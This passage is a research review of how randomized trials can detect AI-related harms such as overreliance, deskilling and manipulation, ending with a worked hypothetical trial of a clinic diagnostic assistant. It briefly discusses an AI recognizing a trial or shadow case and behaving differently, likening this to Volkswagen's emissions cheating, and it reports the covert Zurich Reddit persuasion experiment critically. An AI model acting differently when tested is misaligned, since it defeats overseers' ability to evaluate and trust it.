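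Research on political advertising gives this argument some support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites an analysis of 59 experiments that found advertisements had small effects regardless of the message or audience. A conversation may be more persuasive than an advertisement, but a campaign would still have to get people to have one.

Cheng's experiments also suggest that flattery has less effect when the situation is more real. It made people feel about 2 points more in the right about an imagined conflict but only 1 point more about their own, and its effect on their willingness to make amends was about two-thirds smaller for their own conflict. The two experiments differed in other ways, so realism may not be the whole explanation. But people know much more about their own conflicts than about a written scenario, which may make them harder to sway.

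The argument about attention is weaker for personal advice and companionship, because people already seek these out. In Kirk's pre-trial survey, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Some people outside trials also spend far more time with chatbots than the five minutes a day typical of Fang's trial. Researchers may also screen out the people at greatest risk. Sabour and colleagues, for example, excluded people with certain physical or mental health conditions. The average effect could therefore be smaller in ordinary life than in a trial, while the effect on some users is much larger.

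Following people who already use companion chatbots avoids the artificial setting but creates other problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to survey them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship to lower well-being and less contact with other people. But the study did not randomize anyone, and only 439 people (37.1%) answered the second survey. The researchers statistically corrected for the missing participants, but no correction can establish how those participants were doing. People who had become unhappy with AI companions might have been either less or more willing to answer.

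### The experiment on Reddit

One experiment tested persuasive AI on people who were using a website as usual, because nobody told them about it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to iAfrica, the researchers reported in a draft that the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, judging by how often people marked their view as changed. They also reported that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

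This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, even though it seems to answer the skeptics. People choose which posts to answer, and many forum comments are brief or arrive late, so human comments are not a randomized control group. Users of this forum are also unusually willing to change their minds, and marking a view as changed doesn't show whether the change lasted.

The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. In their instructions to the AI, the researchers falsely claimed that users had consented. In The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the moderators call the experiment "psychological manipulation", while the researchers argue that its benefits outweighed the risks. The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment. The university stood by that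 approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Users of r/ChangeMyView had agreed to let other people challenge their opinions, but not to take part in an experiment with AI. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that study participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks. Without that information, someone who would find the experience distressing has no chance to refuse.

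Asking for consent makes manipulation harder to study, because people who expect to be manipulated may be more careful. But researchers can obtain consent to a study of AI conversations without revealing which chatbot has a hidden aim, then explain everything afterward. Sabour and colleagues gave participants a full explanation afterward, and in the *Tailored to you* trial people could have their data deleted after learning which arm they had been in. On Reddit, people could not decline or withdraw while the experiment was running. The researchers withdrew the study after the criticism, according to a headline quoted in the University of Lucerne's *Secret 'AI' experiment* (2025).

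## Which harms appear only in the field, and which stay out of a trial's reach?

Testing an AI model on its own can give a misleading picture of what happens when people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) ten written medical cases, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of their answers. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to work on the same cases with one of the models or with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Participants using each model named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time.

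The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Participants also had to choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models chose correctly 56.3% of the time on their own, but people did so only about 43% of the time, with or without a model.

Part of the problem was that people left out necessary information. They did so in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and they added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people then had trouble picking the right one. Only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, and people's final answers were hardly more accurate (39%). The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar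 messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

This was a vignette study, so the participants were not ill. It shows why researchers have to test AI with people, but they found this failure without a field trial. Real patients might do better because they know their symptoms first-hand, or worse because they are frightened.

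### Can simulated users stand in for people?

A cheaper substitute is a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this with the same cases, simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their scores also didn't predict which cases people would find difficult. Simulated and real users' scores were unrelated for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing the level of care.

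Simulated users seem to be too easy to help. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who asked an AI agent for customer service. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

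*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) bears more directly on overreliance. Wang and Hu compared simulated users with people in an earlier study, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The best simulated user missed the human rate of reliance by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also predicted differences in reliance between subjects, such as mathematics and law, less accurately than assuming no difference would have (an average error of 8.3 points versus 4.6). Wang and Hu tested only openly available models on a single task, so other models might do better.

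The most favorable evidence for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which tested them on mathematics tutoring and document writing. When given a profile of a real user's background and writing style, their ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. That may be accurate enough to decide which assistants to test with people. But users' ratings miss much of the harm described in earlier sections, and simulated users can't show whether people lose skills by using an assistant.

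### When does a harm need a field trial?

In a laboratory, researchers can watch a real person use a real AI on a realistic task. If a harm depends only on those three things, they can usually find it faster there than in the field, and they know the right answers to the task. They need a field trial when the harm depends on something that a laboratory reproduces badly.

The most obvious harms that appear only in the field are those that come from repeated use. It may take months for a skill to fade or an attachment to form, and few people will spend that long in a laboratory.

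Real incentives and workload also matter, and their effect is hard to predict. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their performance varied less from one radiologist to another. A laboratory study could therefore exaggerate how much radiologists need an AI's help. Some incentives exist only in a particular workplace, such as the pay rules that gave Alibaba's workers a reason to neglect the AI's chats.

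An AI's natural errors may be too rare to study in an exercise. If the AI is wrong in one case in 100 and each case takes five minutes, a participant will see about one error in eight hours. Researchers can plant more errors, but then they no longer measure how people behave when errors are rare.

A harm may also appear only in the field because it depends on who chooses to use the tool. A companion chatbot, for example, might harm only the 2% of people who would talk to it for hours every day. A laboratory experiment that assigns everyone ten minutes a day would not detect this harm. A field trial with unlimited access would include the heavy users, but it could still miss the harm if researchers looked only at the average. If the chatbot lowered heavy users' well-being by one standard deviation, the average for the whole arm would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations.

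Finally, organizations adapt to AI. A hospital with a good AI might hire fewer specialists, shorten appointments or stop training staff for work the AI now does. The Kenyan trial was not designed to reveal such changes, because clinical officers with and without AI worked in the same clinics. To detect them, researchers would have to randomize whole clinics and follow them long enough for managers to react.

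The table applies these conditions to three harms.

| Harm | What a laboratory can show | What needs a field trial |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Whether people accept answers that researchers know are wrong, and whether a warning helps | How often people accept wrong answers when errors are rare, work is waiting and mistakes have consequences |
| Deskilling | Whether people make less effort or do worse right after using AI | Whether professionals lose ability over months, and whether employers stop maintaining their skills |
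| Manipulation | Whether a chatbot with a hidden aim changes people's choices, and whether they notice | Whether people who seek out a chatbot act against their own goals over time, with their own money and relationships |

Laboratories are most useful for studying overreliance because researchers can control the AI's errors. This is easy when the AI is simulated, as it was in seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Field studies matter most for deskilling, since an ability that took years to build is unlikely to disappear during one laboratory session. Failure to learn a new skill is easier to study, and it appeared among programmers after 35 minutes with an AI assistant.

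### Harms that even a field trial can miss

Some harms are too rare for a trial to detect, as Agweyu and colleagues found with deaths and hospital admissions. Incident reports are more useful for these harms, because a single well-documented case can show that a harm is possible and how it happened. The reports don't include how often people used the system, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm, but the developer could disclose that figure. They will still leave out harms that nobody traced to the AI.

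Other harms affect both arms equally. If chatbots help so many people file lawsuits that judges fall behind, every case might take three months longer. A trial that offered a chatbot to half of 2,000 litigants would show no difference in waiting times, because both halves would be in the same queue. Randomizing whole court districts could reveal the delay, but researchers can't do the same for harms that affect an entire society. For those, they can look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who has access to AI, such as an outage that affects only some regions or a law that takes effect in one state before another. It is hard to find an event that changes little else, and people who lose access may switch to another chatbot.

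Some effects take years to appear. If doctors who train with AI fail to learn a skill, the gap may not show until they have to work without AI a decade later. By then, many participants would have left the trial, and most of the control group would probably have used AI at work.

Registries, which collect routine records on large numbers of patients, can cover much longer periods. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) used one to study an older kind of software that helps radiologists find breast cancer. The study covered more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists at 66 American facilities (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). The software did not improve any measure of accuracy, although this evidence is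 observational.

Registries can also show how ordinary working conditions affect performance. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analyzed 2.9 million readings from Norwegian breast cancer screening to see how accuracy varied with an image's position in a batch. If such records also included what an AI had marked, researchers could check whether radiologists catch fewer of the AI's mistakes toward the end of a batch.

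A trial can also mislead if the system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. A field trial is closer to that road test than to the official one, because the AI receives real requests. But the AI might still recognize the trial, perhaps from its instructions, or it might cause harm only in situations that arise later. Randomization makes the two arms comparable with each other but does not ensure that the system will behave the same way after the trial. To detect a change, developers would have to keep monitoring the system and compare its behavior in the two periods. Researchers could also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use.

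### Are the results out of date by the time they appear?

The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o between April and July 2025. By the time its results appeared in June 2026, developers had released much more capable models. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark", not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

This delay is common. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analyzed 11,628 publications. Among those that named a model in the title or abstract, the median randomized trial was published 21 months after the model's release, compared with three months for preprints.

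Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap to researchers' choice of models, not to the time trials take. They found that 62% of randomized trials tested a model family that its developers had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other studies.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The last comparison includes just 22 trials, and the analysis assumes that each study used the newest version of its model family available at publication. A trial that tested an early version of GPT-4 for two years could appear nearly up to date, while a trial that began with ChatGPT in early 2023, when it was new, could appear to have chosen an outdated model. Slow trials may explain more of the gap than Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest.

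Whether an old result is still useful depends partly on how much of the effect comes from the model rather than the people using it. Breast cancer screening provides some evidence that results become outdated. The older software did not improve accuracy in the American registry, but Swedish radiologists with newer AI found a larger share of cancers at screening. The comparison is imperfect because only the Swedish study was randomized, and the radiologists there also used AI to decide how many people should read each image.

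Software development may have changed even faster. METR's first trial found a slowdown, and its second found a possible speedup less than a year later, although METR considers the later data unreliable. Some developers also said that AI agents had changed which tasks they attempted and the quality of their finished work. So people's behavior can change along with the models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarizes interviews in which researchers who have run similar trials describe the same problem.

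Other evidence suggests that some of the ways people respond to AI persist across model versions. In Bean's study, the three models working alone chose the right level of care between 49% and 65% of the time, but people did about equally well with any of them. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so much better models might still make a difference. Students who practiced with GPT-4 in 2023 and participants who practiced with the later GPT-5 both did worse when they then worked on their own, and many in both groups had simply asked for answers.

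Researchers can partly update an old result on overreliance by combining people's past responses with a new model's error rate. In the review of an earlier tool at the Kenyan clinics, 7.8% of visits included potentially harmful advice, and officers at least partly adopted it in 58% of those visits, or about 4.5% of all visits. If a newer model gave such advice in 2% of visits and officers responded as before, they would adopt it in about 1.2% of all visits. If they trusted the newer model more and adopted 90% of its harmful advice, the figure would be 1.8%. The harm would be less frequent in both cases, but the remaining errors might be more serious.

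This calculation does not work for deskilling or manipulation. A more accurate AI gives people less reason to practice, and a more capable one may be more persuasive, so trials of older models could understate both harms.

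## How should a trial be designed to catch these harms?

To catch these harms, researchers have to take the AI away at times, make it wrong on purpose, and keep some people without it long enough for a fair comparison. No completed trial described here did all three. Each step helps detect a particular harm and has its own drawback, so the choice depends on which harm researchers are looking for.

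### Taking the AI away

In a withdrawal test for deskilling, researchers test everyone without AI, randomly assign some of them to work with it, wait, and then test everyone without it again. The second test has to include a group that never had the AI, because skills and patients change over a year for other reasons.

Trials often don't retest people after the AI is removed. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reports that none of the randomized trials it reviewed tested doctors in a later period without AI. The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues did, but it had no group that never used AI. Three of its seven less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after losing the AI, too few to tell whether any of them had become worse. A trial should therefore set a minimum number of unaided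 cases per person.

Some professions already require unaided practice. Gan and Gan cite American rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter and pass an operating test every year. Operators who work too few shifts need 40 hours of supervised work before they can resume. These rules maintain skills as well as check them. In a trial, each unaided session would also be practice, so frequent testing could prevent the skill loss that researchers want to measure. Holding a few short sessions during the year and a longer series at the end would limit this problem. The main drawback of unaided sessions is that people work without a tool that may be helping them.

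Detecting slow harms requires a long-term holdout, a group that goes without the tool for as long as the others use it. The comparison can reveal gradual deskilling, skills that trainees never acquire, or growing attachment to a chatbot. But members of the holdout may start using another AI or drop out, and more will as the trial goes on. Researchers can reduce the number who go without the tool by making the holdout a smaller share of the trial, but the trial then needs more people in total. A trial that needs 1,000 people when split evenly needs about 1,560 if only a fifth are in the holdout, and 312 people go without the tool instead of 500.

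### Planting errors

A trial can measure overreliance by seeding errors in the AI's advice. Researchers collect cases with known answers and write wrong advice that resembles the AI's own mistakes. For each case, they randomly assign each participant to see no advice, correct advice or wrong advice. Overreliance is how much more often people make a particular mistake when the AI recommends it than when they see no advice. The correct advice shows whether people who catch the errors also reject good advice.

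Airports plant fake threats in live baggage screening. Software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage, then tells security officers whether they noticed them (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this. At the European airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the fake threats.

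Officers rated 34% of the pictures as having a visible flaw or showing an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags. Officers who learn to recognize fake-looking images may score well without being good at finding real weapons. Similarly, if the errors planted in AI advice are cruder than natural ones, participants could score well without being good at catching natural errors.

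The airport method is safe because missing a fictional gun lets nothing dangerous onto the plane. But a doctor who misses wrong advice about a real patient may give the wrong drug. Medical trials can avoid this danger with shadow cases, copies of past cases that look like ordinary work but affect nobody's care.

Shadow cases need answers that experts agree on. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed the same 50 decisions by AI systems. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm. Researchers can limit the set to cases where a panel agrees or a later test settled the diagnosis, but this leaves out many of the ambiguous cases where people may rely on AI most.

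Testing individuals also takes many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would give a standard error of about 0.25 for *d′*, which measures how well a person can tell errors from correct work. That is enough to distinguish a good checker from a poor one, but not to track one person's gradual decline, so researchers usually have to combine results from many people.

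### Introducing the tool in a random order

In a stepped-wedge design, every group eventually gets the tool, each at a randomly assigned time. Gan and Gan propose such a study to test whether automated checking weakens people's own ability to find errors. Teams would take a test before receiving the checking tool, and researchers would record how much each team used it and how much practice the team still got at finding errors. Teams would later take tests without the tool. A separate random draw would assign some teams extra training. If the training prevented a decline in their ability to find errors, that would support the idea that lost practice causes the harm.

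The stepped wedge design suits organizations that cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once, but the usual analysis can be badly wrong about harms that build up. It assumes that the tool has its full effect immediately and that the effect then stays constant. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the effect changes with use, the estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each stage, and some weights can be negative.

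Suppose four groups of clinics start using an AI one after another, with five rounds of testing. The AI does no harm at first but later reduces unaided accuracy. The weights below come from Kenny and colleagues' formula, assuming half the variation in clinics' average scores reflects lasting differences between clinics.

| Rounds of testing since starting, including the first | True effect, in percentage points | Weight in the usual analysis |
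|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −4 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −8 | −0.15 |

The true average effect is a loss of 3 points, but the usual analysis would on average give a gain of (−0.05 × −4) + (−0.15 × −8) = 1.4 points.

Researchers can avoid this error by estimating a separate effect for each length of use. However, by the time the first group has used the AI for four rounds, every other group has it too, so no unexposed group is left for comparison. Postponing the last group's start until after the final test solves this problem.

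The model's effect can also depend on the date. If a developer updates the model in July, its effect may change in every clinic that has it, whether the clinic started using it in January or June. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, show that treating an effect that changes with the date as if it changed with length of use, or the reverse, can also produce an estimate with the wrong sign. A trial of deskilling therefore needs a record of every update.

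### Randomizing the same person repeatedly

A micro-randomized trial randomly assigns each participant to a condition every time they use the tool, so each person provides many comparisons. Researchers can therefore test with few participants whether a warning or a different display immediately reduces overreliance.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used the method with 25 graduate students, who practiced for five weeks with patients played by a language model. After each session, software randomly chose one of four review activities. Students either received AI feedback or did not, and they reflected either on the whole session or on particular things they had said. The median student was randomized seven times.

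Students rated AI feedback on particular statements as the most useful, at an average of 5.90 out of 7. Reflecting on the whole session without feedback averaged 4.61, a difference of 1.29 (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). But in the session after this feedback, students made less use of strong questions, one of four skills that a program scored. Louie and colleagues suggest that the students may have been trying other approaches. The result could also be due to chance, because it was one of 12 comparisons (three activities with the baseline, on four skills).

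The ratings are also uncertain, because students gave them after only 91 of 171 sessions and a software bug affected 48% of the decision points in the baseline condition. Even so, the trial shows that 25 people can be enough to detect a large immediate effect.

A trial that switches the same students between sessions with and without AI feedback is poorly suited to detecting harms that develop slowly. If the feedback gradually made students dependent, the dependence would carry over into sessions without feedback, and the difference between conditions would shrink.

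### Measuring effects on other people

Two-stage randomization can detect harm to people who don't have the tool. In the earlier example of 100 applicants competing for ten interviews, researchers would first randomly split 40 separate job markets into two halves. Nobody in one half would get the AI, and some applicants in the other half would. Researchers would then randomly choose those applicants, for example 50 out of every 100.

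In the mixed markets, the AI group gets six interviews and the others get four. In markets without the AI, a group of 50 gets five. Because of the first lottery, researchers can see that applicants without the AI lost one interview, which they could not see in a trial confined to mixed markets. The same design could measure whether doctors without an AI learn from colleagues who have it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way effects spread. Researchers need many separate markets or clinics, however, because even thousands of people in two markets provide only one comparison between markets.

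Researchers also need outcomes from the people served, which are expensive to collect. In the Norwegian study, 46.7% of patients returned a questionnaire. Agweyu and colleagues lost only about 1% of patients in Kenya, but their assistants had to obtain consent and contact details before the visit. They then made daily calls to patients they had not yet reached, if necessary until two weeks after the last patient's follow-up ended.

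In cases of manipulation, the person using the chatbot is often also the person it serves. Researchers can record people's goals before assigning a chatbot, then check weeks later what they bought, whom they contacted or whether they still agree with their decision. A withdrawal test would not detect a bad purchase someone has already made.

### Keeping track of the model

The simplest way to deal with updates is to use one fixed version throughout the trial. If the developer has to replace it, for example because of a security flaw, researchers can randomize which clinics switch first and compare the versions for a few weeks. They can also run both versions on the same shadow cases before the switch. This shows whether the new model makes different mistakes, but not whether people will catch them.

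For each case, the log should record the model version, what the AI recommended, whether the person saw it, and what they did. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that clinicians also record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Reviewers could then spot an increase in cases where both the clinician and the AI are wrong, even if the AI's average accuracy has improved. But writing down an answer first may reduce overreliance, so to measure ordinary use, researchers should require it only in a random sample of cases. Detailed logs also take up clinicians' time and create a privacy risk for patients.

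### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before the trial starts, researchers should set the margin for acceptable harm and a stopping rule for what evidence would be enough to pause the trial. An independent board should monitor the results, because the people running a trial usually want to finish it.

In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, the plan for a stepped-wedge trial of fewer routine tests in Swedish intensive care, provides for monthly reports to independent reviewers, broken down by unit and by whether the reduction in testing is in effect. A review starts if deaths within 30 days reach a numerical threshold. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, a plan for a four-week trial with athletes,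 has a stopping rule but no independent board. Enrollment would stop after a suicide attempt or another specified event, and an ethics committee would have to approve restarting it.

Checking the data repeatedly increases the risk of a false positive. If a tool has no effect and a board tests for a difference at the 5% level at four evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result is about 13%. Boards often accept a higher risk of false positives for harm than for benefit. In *Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants*, a trial in Africa and Asia, the board used a threshold of 0.05 for safety, but stopping early for benefit at the first interim analysis required a p-value below 0.00005. Stopping too soon for an apparent benefit is especially risky with AI because users' skills may fade after the benefit appears.

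### An illustration: 40 clinics and a diagnostic assistant

In a hypothetical trial, 40 clinics with three clinicians each plan to adopt an AI that suggests diagnoses. A lottery determines which 20 get it at the start of the year and which 20 get it after month 12. Introducing it on more dates would spread out the installation work, but fewer clinics would have a full year of use and fewer would remain unexposed.

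| When | 20 clinics with the assistant | 20 waiting clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Month before the start | Four half-day sessions without AI, then the lottery | The same |
| Months 3 and 7 | Two unaided half-days in each month | Two half-days in each month |
| Month 11 | Eight unaided half-days and four with the assistant | Eight half-days |
| Month 12 | 40 shadow cases per clinician | The same |
| After month 12 | Keep the assistant if the results support it | Receive it on the same condition |

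A computer chooses the sessions at random and announces each one on the morning it takes place, so clinics cannot book easier patients. In each session, a visiting physician examines about 14 patients with new complaints after the clinician has seen them, and corrects any mistake before they leave. Nobody uses the assistant during the unaided sessions, so the physician does not need to know which clinics normally have it. Other physicians cover the sessions with the assistant.

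The **primary harm endpoint** is the share of patients for whom the clinician's main diagnosis matches the physician's in the unaided sessions of month 11. The researchers expect the diagnoses to match for 80% of patients in the waiting clinics. Two physicians independently examine some of the patients to show how often physicians agree with each other.

The trial's margin, the largest acceptable loss in diagnostic accuracy, is 5 percentage points, or one more wrong diagnosis for every 20 patients. Patients and clinicians should help choose this figure because it is a judgment about acceptable risk. For comparison, *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that detection fell by 6 percentage points in the Polish colonoscopy study, about 21% of the original rate.

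**Sample size.** To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss if there is really no difference, the trial needs

7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05²,

or about 1,000 unrelated patients per arm. With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.01 between patients at the same clinic, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.99 times as large. The trial then needs about 2,000 patients per arm, or 100 at each of the 20 clinics. Eight sessions with 14 patients each provide 112, which allows for 10% missing data.

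The correlation is the weakest assumption. The Kenyan researchers planned for a variance 1.5 times as large with about 90 patients per clinical officer, which implies a correlation of only 0.006. If it were 0.02 here, 20 clinics could provide no more information than 1,000 unrelated patients (20/0.02), however many people they enrolled, so the trial would need more clinics. The sessions before the lottery provide an early estimate of the correlation, and adjusting for each clinic's starting accuracy would make the final comparison more precise.

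Each clinician sees 40 shadow cases: ten with no advice, 26 with correct advice and four with wrong advice. The assistant is wrong in about 13% of the cases where it gives advice, which is more often than in most real work but much less often than in the Pakistani experiment. The shadow cases come after the unaided sessions so that clinicians in the waiting clinics aren't exposed to the assistant until the main test is over.

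The margin for overreliance is 15 percentage points, meaning that wrong advice should not raise the rate of the planted mistake by more than that. If the assistant gave wrong advice in 8% of real visits and clinicians reacted as they do in the trial, a 15-point increase would add about 1.2 mistakes per 100 visits.

An independent board applies the stopping rule. It reviews deaths, hospital admissions and unaided accuracy after months 3 and 7, and pauses the trial if the whole confidence interval for the loss of accuracy is above 5 points. With so few sessions, the measured loss would have to be around 11 points or more to trigger a pause. The board can also act on a single serious event if the assistant appears to have caused it.

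To limit missing data, the trial offers patients who leave before the second examination another appointment within two days. Clinics stay in their assigned arm even if they stop using the assistant. The trial invites clinicians who change jobs to complete the shadow cases and pays them to do so. The main analysis includes everyone working at the clinic in month 11, and a second analysis includes only those who were there before the lottery.

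The researchers also calculate how different the missing patients would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose observed accuracy is 1 point lower in the assistant clinics, with an interval from 4.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher, which rules out a 5-point loss. If 10% of patients are missing in both arms, and accuracy among them was at least 6 points lower in the assistant clinics, the interval would extend to a 5-point loss or beyond. Such a gap is quite possible, so the researchers should treat this result as fragile and try hard to reach the remaining patients.

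### What the results would mean

The table shows three possible results. The shadow-case figures are for the clinics with the assistant.

| Conclusion | Unaided accuracy with real patients: assistant clinics vs. waiting clinics | Planted mistake in shadow cases: no advice vs. wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Probable deskilling | 72% vs. 80% | 20% vs. 24% |
| Overreliance | 79% vs. 80% | 12% vs. 45% |
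| Neither above its margin | 79% vs. 80% | 12% vs. 15% |

The first row shows a loss of 8 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 12, so the clinicians clearly did worse without the assistant. To check whether reduced effort explains this, the researchers pay a random half of clinicians in both arms for correct answers in the no-advice shadow cases. They use scores from before the lottery to tell whether experienced clinicians got worse or new ones only improved less than new colleagues in the waiting clinics. The second result would suggest a failure to learn.

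In the second row, clinicians can diagnose patients on their own but often follow wrong advice. Comparing them with clinicians at the waiting clinics, who are new to the assistant, helps show whether long use is the cause. If both groups make the planted mistake equally often, the overreliance was probably there from the first day. This comparison is less precise because each arm has only 240 answers with wrong advice. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same clinic, the interval would extend about 13 points either way.

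In the third row, both intervals stay within their margins, but this result applies only to one year with this assistant. A loss of 3 points in unaided accuracy, with an interval from 6.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher, would be inconclusive because it would show neither harm nor an acceptable level of safety. Clinicians could also show both harms at once.

Deskilling would not necessarily be a reason to give up the assistant. Suppose accuracy is 88% with the assistant, 72% when it is off, and 80% in clinics that never had it. Clinics with the assistant gain 8 points when it works and lose 8 when it is off, so their average accuracy is higher if it is off less than half of the time. But patients who arrive during a failure are worse off than they would be in a clinic that never had it. Regular unaided practice or a plan to postpone difficult cases might protect them while giving up less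 of the benefit than removing the assistant would.

### What participants should agree to

Planting errors in live care is hard to justify when researchers can answer most of the same questions with shadow cases. Software could in principle reveal a planted error just before a doctor's order took effect, but this safeguard might fail or delay urgent treatment. Doctors who discover such errors might also start rejecting good advice about other patients. Shadow cases instead take up clinicians' time, which would total 400 hours in the illustration at five minutes per case.

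The clinicians have to consent to wrong advice in some shadow cases, but they need not know which ones. This deception is more limited than in the Zurich experiment, whose participants did not know they were in a study. After the trial, researchers should show the clinicians every planted error and the correct answer, so that nobody remembers false advice as fact. Telling them after each case would correct mistakes sooner, but it would also train them to look for errors and change what the trial measures.

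Clinicians may refuse to take part if their employer can see their scores. At many European airports, officers who miss too many fictional threats have to retrain and pass a test before they can screen luggage again. That rule makes sense for a safety program, but in research it could encourage people to share answers. A trial can keep scores confidential and state in the consent form that it will make an exception for anyone who appears to be a danger to patients.

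Patients need to know about the second examination and how researchers will use their data. They should be able to decline both and still receive care. They cannot easily choose their trial arm when researchers randomize whole clinics, but they should know that their clinic may be using AI. In Kenya, patients gave written consent after learning that an AI tool would assist clinicians. Staff consent was harder to manage, and 570 visits involved clinical officers who had not consented.

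Withholding a tool is easiest to defend when experts do not know whether it helps overall, or when there are too few copies or trainers to supply everyone at once. A lottery is a fair way to decide who gets it first. Kenny and colleagues note that researchers often choose a stepped-wedge design because withholding a treatment entirely seems unethical. But this design ends with every clinic using the tool, which exposes everyone if the tool turns out to be harmful, so the rollout should depend on the results. If earlier trials have shown that a tool prevents deaths, withholding it for long would be wrong. Researchers could still test skills with shadow cases, or compare different amounts of unaided practice among people who all have the tool.

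### Who pays, and who controls the data?

The illustration requires about 10,000 second examinations. At 20 minutes each, they would take almost 3,400 hours of physicians' time, or about $200,000 at an assumed $60 an hour, before any other costs. A single group of clinics has little reason to pay this much for results that every other buyer could use for free. Health insurers, public research funders and large hospital systems have more reason to share the cost, because they bear the consequences of harm across many clinics.

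The vendor could also contribute, since it profits from the tool. But a company that pays for a trial may prefer one that is too small or too short to find harm. It could instead pay into a fund and let an independent body choose the researchers and approve the design. Regulators or large buyers could make this a condition of approval or purchase, so that a company willing to look for harm is not at a disadvantage.

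Control of the data matters as much as funding. A vendor that runs the system may hold the only record of what the AI recommended and which version was in use. The clinics also have an interest in a good result. Several researchers in the earlier study at Penda Health, by Korom and colleagues, were affiliated with the clinic network. In the later trial, assistants independent of Penda followed up patients, and an outside panel judged the outcomes. The researchers plan to deposit anonymized patient outcomes and AI inputs and outputs in a repository they do not control, while the full medical records remain private.

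A contract signed before randomization can prevent many disputes. It should require the system to copy each log entry to an independent server as it is created, so that nobody can edit the record later. It should also require the vendor to announce every update and prohibit it from blocking publication. The vendor may need to check a draft for trade secrets, but the contract should set a deadline for that review.

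The vendor should not see the shadow cases or their answers before the trial ends, because it could adjust the model to do well on them. Researchers also need to remove anything that lets the model distinguish a shadow case from a real patient, such as an unusual record number, because the model might otherwise behave differently on the shadow cases.
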